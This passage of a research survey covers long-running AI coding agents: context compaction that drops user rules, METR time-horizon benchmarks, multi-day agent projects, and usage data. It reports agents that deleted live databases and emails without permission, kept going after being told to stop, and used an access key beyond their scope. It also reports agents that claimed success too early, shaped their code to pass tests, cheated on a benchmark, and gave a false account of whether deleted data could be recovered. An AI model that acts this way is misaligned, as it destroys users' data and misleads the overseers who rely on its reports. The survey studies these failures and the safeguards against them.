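Salle and colleagues ran the most realistic comparison, using the open-source coding agent OpenCode. The tasks included rebuilding programs from the ProgramBench benchmark and writing code to reproduce research papers from another benchmark, PaperBench.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have million-token windows, scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The lower threshold led to many more compactions, between 15 and 28 per run on average for the OpenAI models. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at the lower threshold, scoring 0.38 on PaperBench at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more.

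None of the four alternatives did better than an ordinary summary, and some did worse with particular models. When the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, Opus 4.6 kept its PaperBench score, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. GPT-5.4's score fell just as far when the harness removed the model's earlier reasoning before the summary. Saving the complete history in a file gave no benefit. Salle and colleagues argue that an agent on these tasks can recover most of what it needs from the code it has already saved to disk.

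The comparison covered three papers and two programs, with two runs per setting, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers compared scores, not numbers of calls, and the agents had hours for each job, so a tripling of look-ups like GPT-5.5's could have gone unnoticed.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) reports less favourable results. Models cut histories from search, coding and workspace tasks to a tenth of their length, and an agent then had to continue from the shortened version. Success rates averaged 56.7% and ranged from 46.0% to 68.5% depending on which model shortened the history.

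Removing irrelevant tool output looks safer for coding. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment by Lindenbauer and others in which agents that cleared old results solved as many SWE-bench Verified problems as agents that summarised, at lower cost. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) removes irrelevant sections of a file as the agent reads it. On one problem from the Django web framework, the ordinary agent read widely and ran out of resources, while the pruning agent finished in 56 steps and used 83% fewer tokens. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the benefit, so it isn't typical. Across all of SWE-bench Verified, a later version, *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026), raised the success rate of the model MiMo-V2-Flash by 3.8%.

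### Whether rules survive compaction

If a user's prohibition disappears from an agent's history, the agent can't recover it from the code. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a loss with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent's instructions were to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but didn't approve any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

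Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the prohibition. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries kept it (8%), which is strong evidence that losing the rule caused most of the violations. When the user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the shortened versions kept 17% of the rules on average. They also tested 126 rules from real GitHub issues, using the histories of coding agents that had worked on those issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of these rules. Rules about how to work survived least often. Stating a rule late in the session or labeling it as important helped, but one model that did better with the label still kept only 38% of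 rules.

The survival rate was higher in real coding sessions. Salle and colleagues found that 81% of 269 instructions, drawn from 44 sessions between people and Claude Code, survived the next compaction. A second AI judge put the rate at 75.5%. Part of the difference is probably due to the models, because Wang and colleagues mainly used small or open ones. Another part comes from the kind of instruction, as summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

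Summaries lose more of the agent's constraints as a run goes on. To prevent cheating, ProgramBench forbids the agent from copying the original program, using the internet or submitting a version derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the harness had explicitly instructed the model to keep constraints. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a lost rule seldom reappears.

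The average summary omitted 2.73 of the three rules with GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 with GPT-5.4 and 0.51 with Opus 4.6. The OpenAI models also seem to have compacted their history more often, so they may account for most of the late summaries and some of the apparent increase in omitted rules.

In the runs by Salle and colleagues, cheating began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the window. They did not find that losing the rules caused cheating, and they suggest that cheating may even cause the rules to be lost, because a model that is already breaking a rule is less likely to repeat it in a summary.

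The most effective remedy in these experiments was to store the rules in a list separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any rule into the list, which the harness added after every summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the rules. They also tested whether a model would follow the rules by asking it to choose between two actions, only one of which was allowed. It chose correctly about 54% of the time with ordinary summaries, hardly better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. The extra work took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history because the small model read only what the user wrote.

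A separate list also avoids a problem with the wording around some summaries. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that an agent called Hermes introduces each summary with an instruction to treat it as "background reference, NOT as active instructions". This should stop the agent from repeating finished work, but it could also lead the agent to disregard a prohibition preserved in the summary.

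## Benchmarks that measure the length of task an agent can finish

The experiments above changed one limit at a time. METR, whose test results Ord and Hamilton analysed, instead measures how large a job an agent can finish when its limits are generous. It reports this as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can finish with a given chance of success. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), the METR researchers who introduced the measure, set that chance at 50% and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

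### From test results to a horizon

METR's test suite had 228 tasks for most of 2026, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. A program checks whether each result is correct. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable times and used an expert's estimate instead.

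According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

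80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR estimated h at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A β of 0.6 comes close to METR's results for that model and gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. With these values, the curve predicts that Opus 4.6 will complete 82% of tasks that take a person one hour, 50% of those that take 12 hours and 40% of those that take 24 hours.

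### Human hours and running time

METR (2026) describes the horizon as an amount of human labour. It lists as a common misreading the idea that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can work alone for 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and have less to look up. A task that takes a person four hours might therefore take an agent less than one.

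An agent with a short time horizon can also run for days. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. An agent doing such a task needs to remember those failures, but a summary of its history can omit them.

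The people in METR's tests also start without background knowledge of the project. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, so an experienced programmer working on familiar code would probably need less time than the horizon suggests.

Each run has a token limit and a time limit, which can affect the measurement because a limit set too low would make the model fail tasks it could otherwise do. After the runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. It also looks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the intended work. METR doesn't state the size of the limits, or how many tokens it considers enough, in its explanation of its method.

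That check is meant to keep the budget from affecting the result. A time horizon therefore estimates what a model can do with plenty of tokens. It doesn't measure how much of that ability would remain under a cap of 25 calls, or whether ten times the budget would add anything. The harness can also affect the estimate. When METR moved the same tasks to new testing software, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes and the one for GPT-4o fell from 9 to 6, although both changes were small compared with the margins of error.

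### Testing the constant-hazard model

If an agent were equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, as Ord first proposed, its 80% horizon would be log₂(1.25), or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR first reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes.

METR has since raised the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes, using a larger test suite. In March 2026 it also corrected a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too flat. The mistake had lengthened the 50% horizons of recent models and shortened their 80% horizons, so the correction raises the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, but not to 0.32. A 20% reduction in the 50% horizon, the largest for any recent model, would leave Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 16 minutes. For the ratio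 to be 0.32, its 80% horizon would then have to be 82 minutes, three times the value first reported. For Opus 4.6, METR's corrected figures imply a ratio of about 0.10.

The next table compares the two models of failure for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Time the task takes a person | Success on METR's curve (β = 0.6) | Success at a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 99% |
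| 1 hour | 82% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |

The constant-hazard model overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. Part of the mismatch comes from how METR fits its curve, because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, which raised the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon above 0.22.

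Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizons without those errors, using four kinds of curve on both the full suite and only the tasks it had never published. The eight resulting ratios are between 0.17 and 0.23. METR considers these corrections very uncertain, but they suggest that the constant-hazard model is off by less than a factor of two, compared with more than three in the original figures.

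Differences between tasks of the same length can account for the rest. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the others. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3% of them.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate falls below 80% at a task length of only 21 minutes because of the hard tasks, but stays above 50% until nearly two hours because of the easy ones. The ratio of the first length to the second is 0.18, even though the hazard on each task is constant.

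The choice of curve matters much less for comparing models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both curves to mathematical programming problems, which ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten because it doesn't model how difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. He says METR's figure applies to a task of typical difficulty for its length, and a randomly chosen task would often be much harder. He probably overstates the error, because METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks of each length, including the hard ones, so the curve already reflects much of the variation.

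### Whether longer tasks are harder

Human time is a useful scale only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes people.

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. This was roughly true over most of the range, but among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder. A model whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains.

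Nguyen and Fithian fitted new curves that allow for the flat stretch and tested them on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The new curves beat an improved version of METR's own on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so this part of the critique changes the estimates for older models more than those for recent ones. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

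They also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the plot was almost identical to METR's chart, so that chart may be a better measure of general ability on these tasks than of the length of task a model can finish.

Their warning about longer tasks matters more for current models. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily once tasks take more than a day. If it levels off again, a jump from one-day to one-week tasks could reflect a small improvement. In some fields the scale hardly works. On questions about videos, for example, METR found little connection between how long people took and how often AI succeeded.

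Neither METR's curve nor the new ones account for how long the AI worked or how many tokens it used, so they can't show what more time or tokens would add.

### When the tasks became too short

By the spring of 2026 the best models could do most of METR's longest tasks. The first three rows below date from before the March correction.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
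| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the upper end of the model's range. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which explains its very wide interval. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration that winter was real or a statistical accident.

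In May, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* also placed the model at the upper edge of METR's range. The figure of "at least 16 hours" therefore reflects the limits of the test as much as the model's ability.

Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The rest were estimates. METR thinks the times for most of its longest tasks are too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Counting every task above eight hours as exactly eight reduced the horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%.

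A handful of tasks could also change the result substantially. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the ones responsible for most of the difference. Those were machine-learning optimisation tasks, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at.

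In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus also objected to the excitement over Mythos Preview because success half the time is a low bar, and said the suite would still have been hard enough if METR had required 80% or 95%. The threshold matters for unattended work, since few people would leave an agent alone for hours with a 50% chance of success. METR replies that it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately without many more tasks, all of them very short, and that even a few broken ones would distort the result. METR's 80% horizon is therefore more useful than its 50% horizon for deciding what to delegate, although Opus 4.6's was only about 70 minutes.

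### The update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR replaced its old measurements with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal cites the technology publication The Information for both figures. They fit the earlier measurements fairly well, since an increase from 12 hours in February to a 40-hour week in September is one doubling every four months. However, the February and September figures come from different sets of tasks, and the February figure has an interval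 of 5 to 66 hours.

Models did much worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report on two such tests. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

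MIT Technology Review connects this to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to show, as in choosing a new direction for research. The same difference affects what an agent can do with a larger budget. An agent that can run tests may use another hundred tool calls to find and repair its mistakes, while an agent designing an evaluation can use them to write ten more designs but still has to work out which one is good.

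Most real software work falls between these extremes. METR says its older tasks were much cleaner than ordinary paid work, and that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart therefore greatly overestimate what agents can do inside companies. He points to data from OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. A few hours is far less than a working week, but the two figures cover different kinds of work and different sets of models, so they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

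## Reports of long unattended runs and of what went wrong in some

A program can check the results of METR's tasks, and runs on most of them last less than a day. Several companies have let agents work on one large project for days and published accounts of it. These accounts describe how people prepared the runs and where the agents got stuck, and four are detailed enough to compare. Most of the accounts, however, come from companies that sell the agents.

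| Project | Length of the run | Agents | Reported use | Code produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design tool (OpenAI) | About 25 hours | 1 | 13 million tokens | 30,000 lines |
| Web browser (Cursor) | About a week | Hundreds or more | 10 million tool calls | Over a million lines |
| C compiler (Anthropic) | Two weeks | 16 | 2 billion input and 140 million output tokens, just under $20,000 | 100,000 lines |
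| Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 11 days | Dozens | About 6 billion output tokens | 13 million lines |

### A design tool in 25 hours

A developer at OpenAI gave Codex an empty repository, full access and the task of building a tool for designing app screens. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* reports that a single agent, using GPT-5.3-Codex, worked on it for about 25 hours without interruption.

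The developer had written a specification with goals, hard constraints and a definition of "done". Codex first turned this into a plan of small milestones, each with commands to check it. Codex had standing instructions to fix any failed check before moving on and to keep each change within the plan. It also kept a file of its progress and decisions, so the developer could leave for hours and still find out what had happened.

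The finished tool had live collaboration, comments, version history and export to code. OpenAI calls it "not perfect or production-ready". The account is good evidence that one agent can follow a plan for a day. It includes no count of tests passed or faults remaining, and no outside review, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the code.

The total of 13 million tokens probably excludes most of the text that Codex re-read. The example agent from the earlier cost calculations would read 13 million tokens in 107 calls, and a 25-hour run probably made many more calls than that.

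### Cursor's browser

Cursor's browser project began with one agent. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and then repeatedly telling it to keep going. The model lost track of its work, stopped and declared success far too early, and got stuck on difficult parts.

Lin, an engineer at Cursor, next tried giving many agents equal roles and a shared file for claiming tasks. Agents held the lock on this file for too long or failed to release it, so 20 agents did only as much work as one to three. The agents also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

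In the final design, planners divide the project into tasks and write no code. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the repository and sends a report to the planner that requested the task. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that these agents worked for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines. They made ten million tool calls. Under Cursor's old cap of 25 calls, a user would have had to press "Continue" 400,000 times, about once every 1.5 seconds.

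Lin's first post mentions hundreds of agents, but *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) quotes Lin as saying that about 2,000 ran at the peak, with some 300 on each machine. Lin could stop a run but not redirect it, and rewrote the instructions between runs. During a run, the agents got feedback from the compiler, copies of the official web standards, and screenshots that they compared with a correct image of the page.

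Cursor published the code, so outsiders could test it. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 16 January 2026) reported that compilation failed with 34 errors and that none of the last 100 versions compiled cleanly. The project had accepted recent changes even though its automatic checks were failing.

Lin later wrote that the system tolerated errors on purpose. When Cursor required every change to be correct, a single typo could halt the whole group of agents, because many tried to fix it at once and got in each other's way. Lin said the error rate stayed small and constant, and that an agent should clean up a copy of the code before a release. Cursor had announced the browser without a clean copy or instructions for building it.

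Cursor soon added instructions. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a commentary with the same title as Lin's post, Willison (2026) reports that he followed them on 19 January and got a working browser window. It isn't clear whether agents or people had repaired the build. The pages were legible and looked mostly right, though Google's home page had badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign floating near one of them. JavaScript, which most modern websites need, did not work because an agent had switched it off while others were still writing the engine for it.

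Opinions of the code were less favourable. R&D World reported that a maintainer of Servo, another browser engine, considered it badly tangled. Jonas Nelle, who works on long-running agents at Cursor, told Fortune (2026) that he would not replace Chrome with the new browser, though he thought it better than anything earlier models could have built.

The agents had also taken some parts from existing software, including a library that computes page layouts, although Cursor had told them to build the browser from scratch. Lin blamed the instructions, which had not specified the acceptable libraries. A later run with a list of forbidden libraries did not have this problem.

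### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks. Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session with an empty history whenever the previous one ended. The agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions, which lasted an average of at most about 2.7 hours and cost an average of about $10.

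An agent claimed a task by creating a file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git made the second agent choose a different one. This worked better than Cursor's shared file, probably because agents with different tasks never had to wait for the same lock.

Although the agents' sessions were unattended, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, stayed involved in the project. Carlini put most of the effort into tests and other feedback, and added to them as the agents made mistakes. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks to block such changes. The agents also got stuck compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then built a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and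 the remaining files with the agents' compiler. This let each agent look for a different bug in different files.

The resulting compiler can build a working Linux for three types of processor. It compiles large programs such as the database SQLite, runs the game Doom and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. On ordinary PCs, it still relies on GCC for an early stage of starting Linux, because its own code for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The code it produces is less efficient than what GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations, but further changes often broke something else.

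In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the compiler Clang, reviews the code and its history as an outsider. He describes the compiler as a competent textbook design, like something a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project, but several design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests. He expected the compiler to do poorly on code unlike the test suites, and its public list of bugs appeared to confirm this. He also thought Claude had effectively translated large parts of GCC and LLVM, another established compiler, from its training data. The agents had no internet access, but they were working on a problem that people had already solved and documented thoroughly.

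### A computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The best-documented recent run took place in August 2026 and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, and Claude's task was to rewrite the argument in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. Proofs written for people skip many steps, so the Lean version needed 29,511 intermediate theorems.

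Dozens of agents finished it in 11 days. They used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and produced about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* gives Fable 5.1's price as $50 per million output tokens. At that price, the output alone would cost about $300,000.

The first attempts failed. The agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform designed by the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab involved, the platform is built around a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents could see which statements still needed a proof and search for results to reuse. This kept the plan and the record of progress in one place, outside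 any agent's context window.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes a timeline of the run. People wrote only one line of Lean code, the statement of the theorem, and occasionally commented on priorities. Before agents worked on a statement, others usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent noticed a mistake in another's planned proof, and the second agent checked and dropped the plan. The agents were worse at estimating time. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three more weeks for one major theorem, which they proved that evening.

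Anthropic could check this result much more thoroughly than anyone could check the browser or the compiler. Lean accepted the whole proof, and so did two independent checking programs, one of which also confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement. Kevin Buzzard, who runs a project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem, reviewed the proof and said it relied only on the axioms of mathematics. His project has £1 million for five years, and he wondered whether Anthropic had spent more.

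A correct proof can still be poor code. Anthropic says that most of the proof is machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, would accept. The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects.

### How much came from preparation

None of these projects could have run unattended with a cap of 25 calls, and individual agents also needed more than that. In the interview with Willison, Lin showed one of the machines building a later version of the browser. After about 46 hours, its agents had finished 232 tasks, were working on 111 more and had taken in 12.9 billion tokens, an average of about 38 million per task across finished and unfinished tasks. If the display counts re-read text, that is roughly 190 calls per task at the example agent's rate.

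High limits were not enough. Lin's first agent could continue for as long as Lin kept prompting it, but it still failed. Anthropic's attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem also failed until the agents had a shared plan. Adding agents did not help by itself, as Lin found with the shared file and Carlini found with the Linux kernel.

In all four successful runs, the agents had a written goal, automatic checks and a record of progress outside the context window. Most also started fresh contexts regularly, though OpenAI's agent worked for 25 hours in one session. None of the accounts attributes the success to a larger context window. Carlini kept useless text out of the window by having the tests print a few lines and save the rest in a file. Carlini also found that Claude had no sense of time and would run tests for hours, so there was a faster option that ran only 1% or 10% of them.

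Results also depended on the model. When Carlini gave the same compiler project to earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large program. Opus 4.6 produced one that could. Lin found that Opus 4.5 stopped early and took shortcuts, and that GPT-5.2 gave better results. But Lin also changed how the agents were organised, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

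Hu (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, comes closer to separating the effect of preparation from that of the model. The study tested three pairings of a coding agent and a model, each working both normally and inside a system that repeats a cycle of planning, coding and testing. The system limits each cycle to a small addition and uses a separate evaluation to check the result. After three cycles, scores were on average 52% higher, which would turn a score of 30 into about 46. Three cycles probably used more tokens than a normal run, so some of the gain may come from a larger token budget. In a longer trial, the system worked on a first-person shooter game for several days and more than 70 cycles.

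Carlini told Claude to keep going until the compiler was perfect. In *Long-running coding agents*, Hall (2026), a programmer, advises against this kind of instruction because it is expensive and the agent can never satisfy it. He recommends giving each run an owner, an expected result and a stopping point. Reaching a limit on time or tool calls is then a signal to inspect the work. The compiler project was closer to this advice than its prompt suggests, because although Carlini's loop never ended, each session inside it took on a small task, and the tests showed when that task was complete.

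The running times also don't include the work of preparation. Lin's browser research took about three weeks to produce a one-week run, and Carlini had to find or write most of the tests.

### Gorman's objection

Jason Gorman, who trains programmers, doubts that such runs succeed at all. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026), he argues that agents often fail without anyone noticing, which he calls "silent failing". An agent gets a task wrong and reports success, perhaps after deleting a failing test or writing the expected answer into the code. It then builds on the mistake. Gorman says that mutation testing, in which a programmer deliberately adds faults to the code to check whether the tests detect them, usually exposes the problem. He cites Cursor's browser and Anthropic's compiler as examples and says that neither worked.

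The browser partly supports his view. The published code did not compile when Cursor announced the browser. Cursor did not mention this in its announcement, and readers learned it from an outsider. The agents had not hidden the failures, which were publicly visible in the project's automatic checks. Three days after the critical post, Willison was using the browser to read web pages, so it is no longer accurate to say that it doesn't work.

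Gorman's description fits the compiler less well. It builds Linux and SQLite, so it works in the ordinary sense, and Carlini published a list of its faults with the first announcement. But Lattner found that the agents had shaped the design to pass tests, which is close to what Gorman describes, because a user who looked only at the 99% pass rate would expect too much of the compiler. Gorman gives no mutation-testing results for either project, though they would have tested his claim more directly. Carlini has a similar worry, and writes that people can easily see tests pass and assume the job is done, when it rarely is.

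Gorman also says there is no corroborated evidence of reliable long autonomous work. He wrote this in October, about six weeks after Anthropic published the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An agent could not have hidden a false step in that proof, because Lean would have rejected it, and outsiders can rerun the check. The proof shows that mistakes don't have to accumulate until a long run fails. But it took several failed attempts and a new platform, so it doesn't show that the next project of this size would succeed.

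His objection is therefore strongest where the checks are incomplete. Unlike a proof checker, which fully checks a proof's correctness, a test suite covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and no test can confirm that a design tool is pleasant to use. OpenAI's published account of its design tool would look the same whether or not the tool contained many silent failures.

### Agents that deleted data or stopped themselves

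In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. He reported that the agent had deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than a thousand executives, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate live databases from development databases.

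In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had a similar experience with OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. This worked on a small test inbox, but on the real one the agent began deleting messages and continued after Yue told it from a phone to stop. Yue had to run to the computer to end the process. Yue thought the size of the inbox had triggered compaction, which lost the instruction to wait. The email experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this, since their agent broke the same kind of instruction far more often when the summary left it out.

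The later case is from April 2026. Jer Crane, whose company PocketOS makes software for car rental firms, reported that Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database with a single request to its hosting provider, Railway. The agent had been working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with access credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage that it assumed belonged to the test environment. The key permitted more actions than Crane had realised. The deletion also removed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same place as the data. Railway later recovered the data.

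In a milder accident during the compiler project, one of Carlini's agents ran a command that ended every shell process in its environment, including the loop that kept restarting the agent. The only harm Carlini reports is that the loop stopped. He advises running such loops only in a container, which isolates them from the rest of the computer.

| Incident | Would a cap of 25 calls have prevented it? | A larger window? | An enforced permission check? | A backup? |
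|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | No | Probably not | Yes | No, but the rollback restored the data |
| OpenClaw inbox | No, but it might have limited the losses | Possibly | Yes | No, but it could have restored the messages |
| PocketOS database | No | No | Yes | No, but a copy stored elsewhere would have limited the damage |
| Compiler agent's loop | No | No | Yes | Not needed |

A call cap does little in these cases because one disastrous command can do all the damage, and it may come at call 5 as easily as at call 200. A cap reduces the number of chances for such a mistake, but the chances return if a person presses "Continue". A cap would have helped most with the inbox, where the agent deleted messages over time.

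A larger window would have helped only if the agent had lost an instruction through compaction, and of these cases only Yue's has evidence of that. Lemkin's agent later acknowledged that it had broken his instruction, which suggests the text was still available to it. But an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and this agent was also wrong about whether the data could be restored.

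In all four cases, a permission check would have worked only if something other than the model enforced it. Lemkin and Yue had both asked their agents to wait for permission, but the software allowed the deletions anyway. For PocketOS, the check had to be at Railway or in the access key, because a rule in Cursor that covered only file edits would not have stopped a request to another company's server. The person giving permission also has to understand the request. Crane might have approved the deletion if the agent had described it as clearing test storage.

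### Why single reports can't give a success rate

People publish unusual runs. A company that builds a browser in a week has a reason to announce it, and a user who loses a database has a reason to warn others. People have little reason to report that an agent completed a routine upgrade in three hours, or that it spent $20 and produced nothing useful.

This makes both the successes and the disasters hard to interpret. If an agent has a 10% chance of completing a type of project, a company that tries 20 such projects has an 88% chance of at least one success to publish. If agents destroy data in one run out of 100,000, a million runs will produce about ten incidents, enough to make the problem look common. Anthropic mentions the failed attempts in its account of the Fermat proof, which makes the account more informative than most, but doesn't say how many there were.

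## Usage data on how long agents are left to work

Companies that operate or monitor coding agents have records of routine runs, which people seldom write about. In these records, an agent usually works for about a minute at a time, and about one turn in a thousand lasts 45 minutes or more. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them, but its data don't prove this.

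### How long a user turn lasts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed user turns in interactive Claude Code sessions, from when Claude began working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. A typical session has about four turns, so a turn this long occurs in roughly one session in 250. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed stable.

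The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that newcomers were one cause, because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Another may have been the end of the holidays, when people returned from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space reports that the length of these turns recovered with the release of Opus 4.6.

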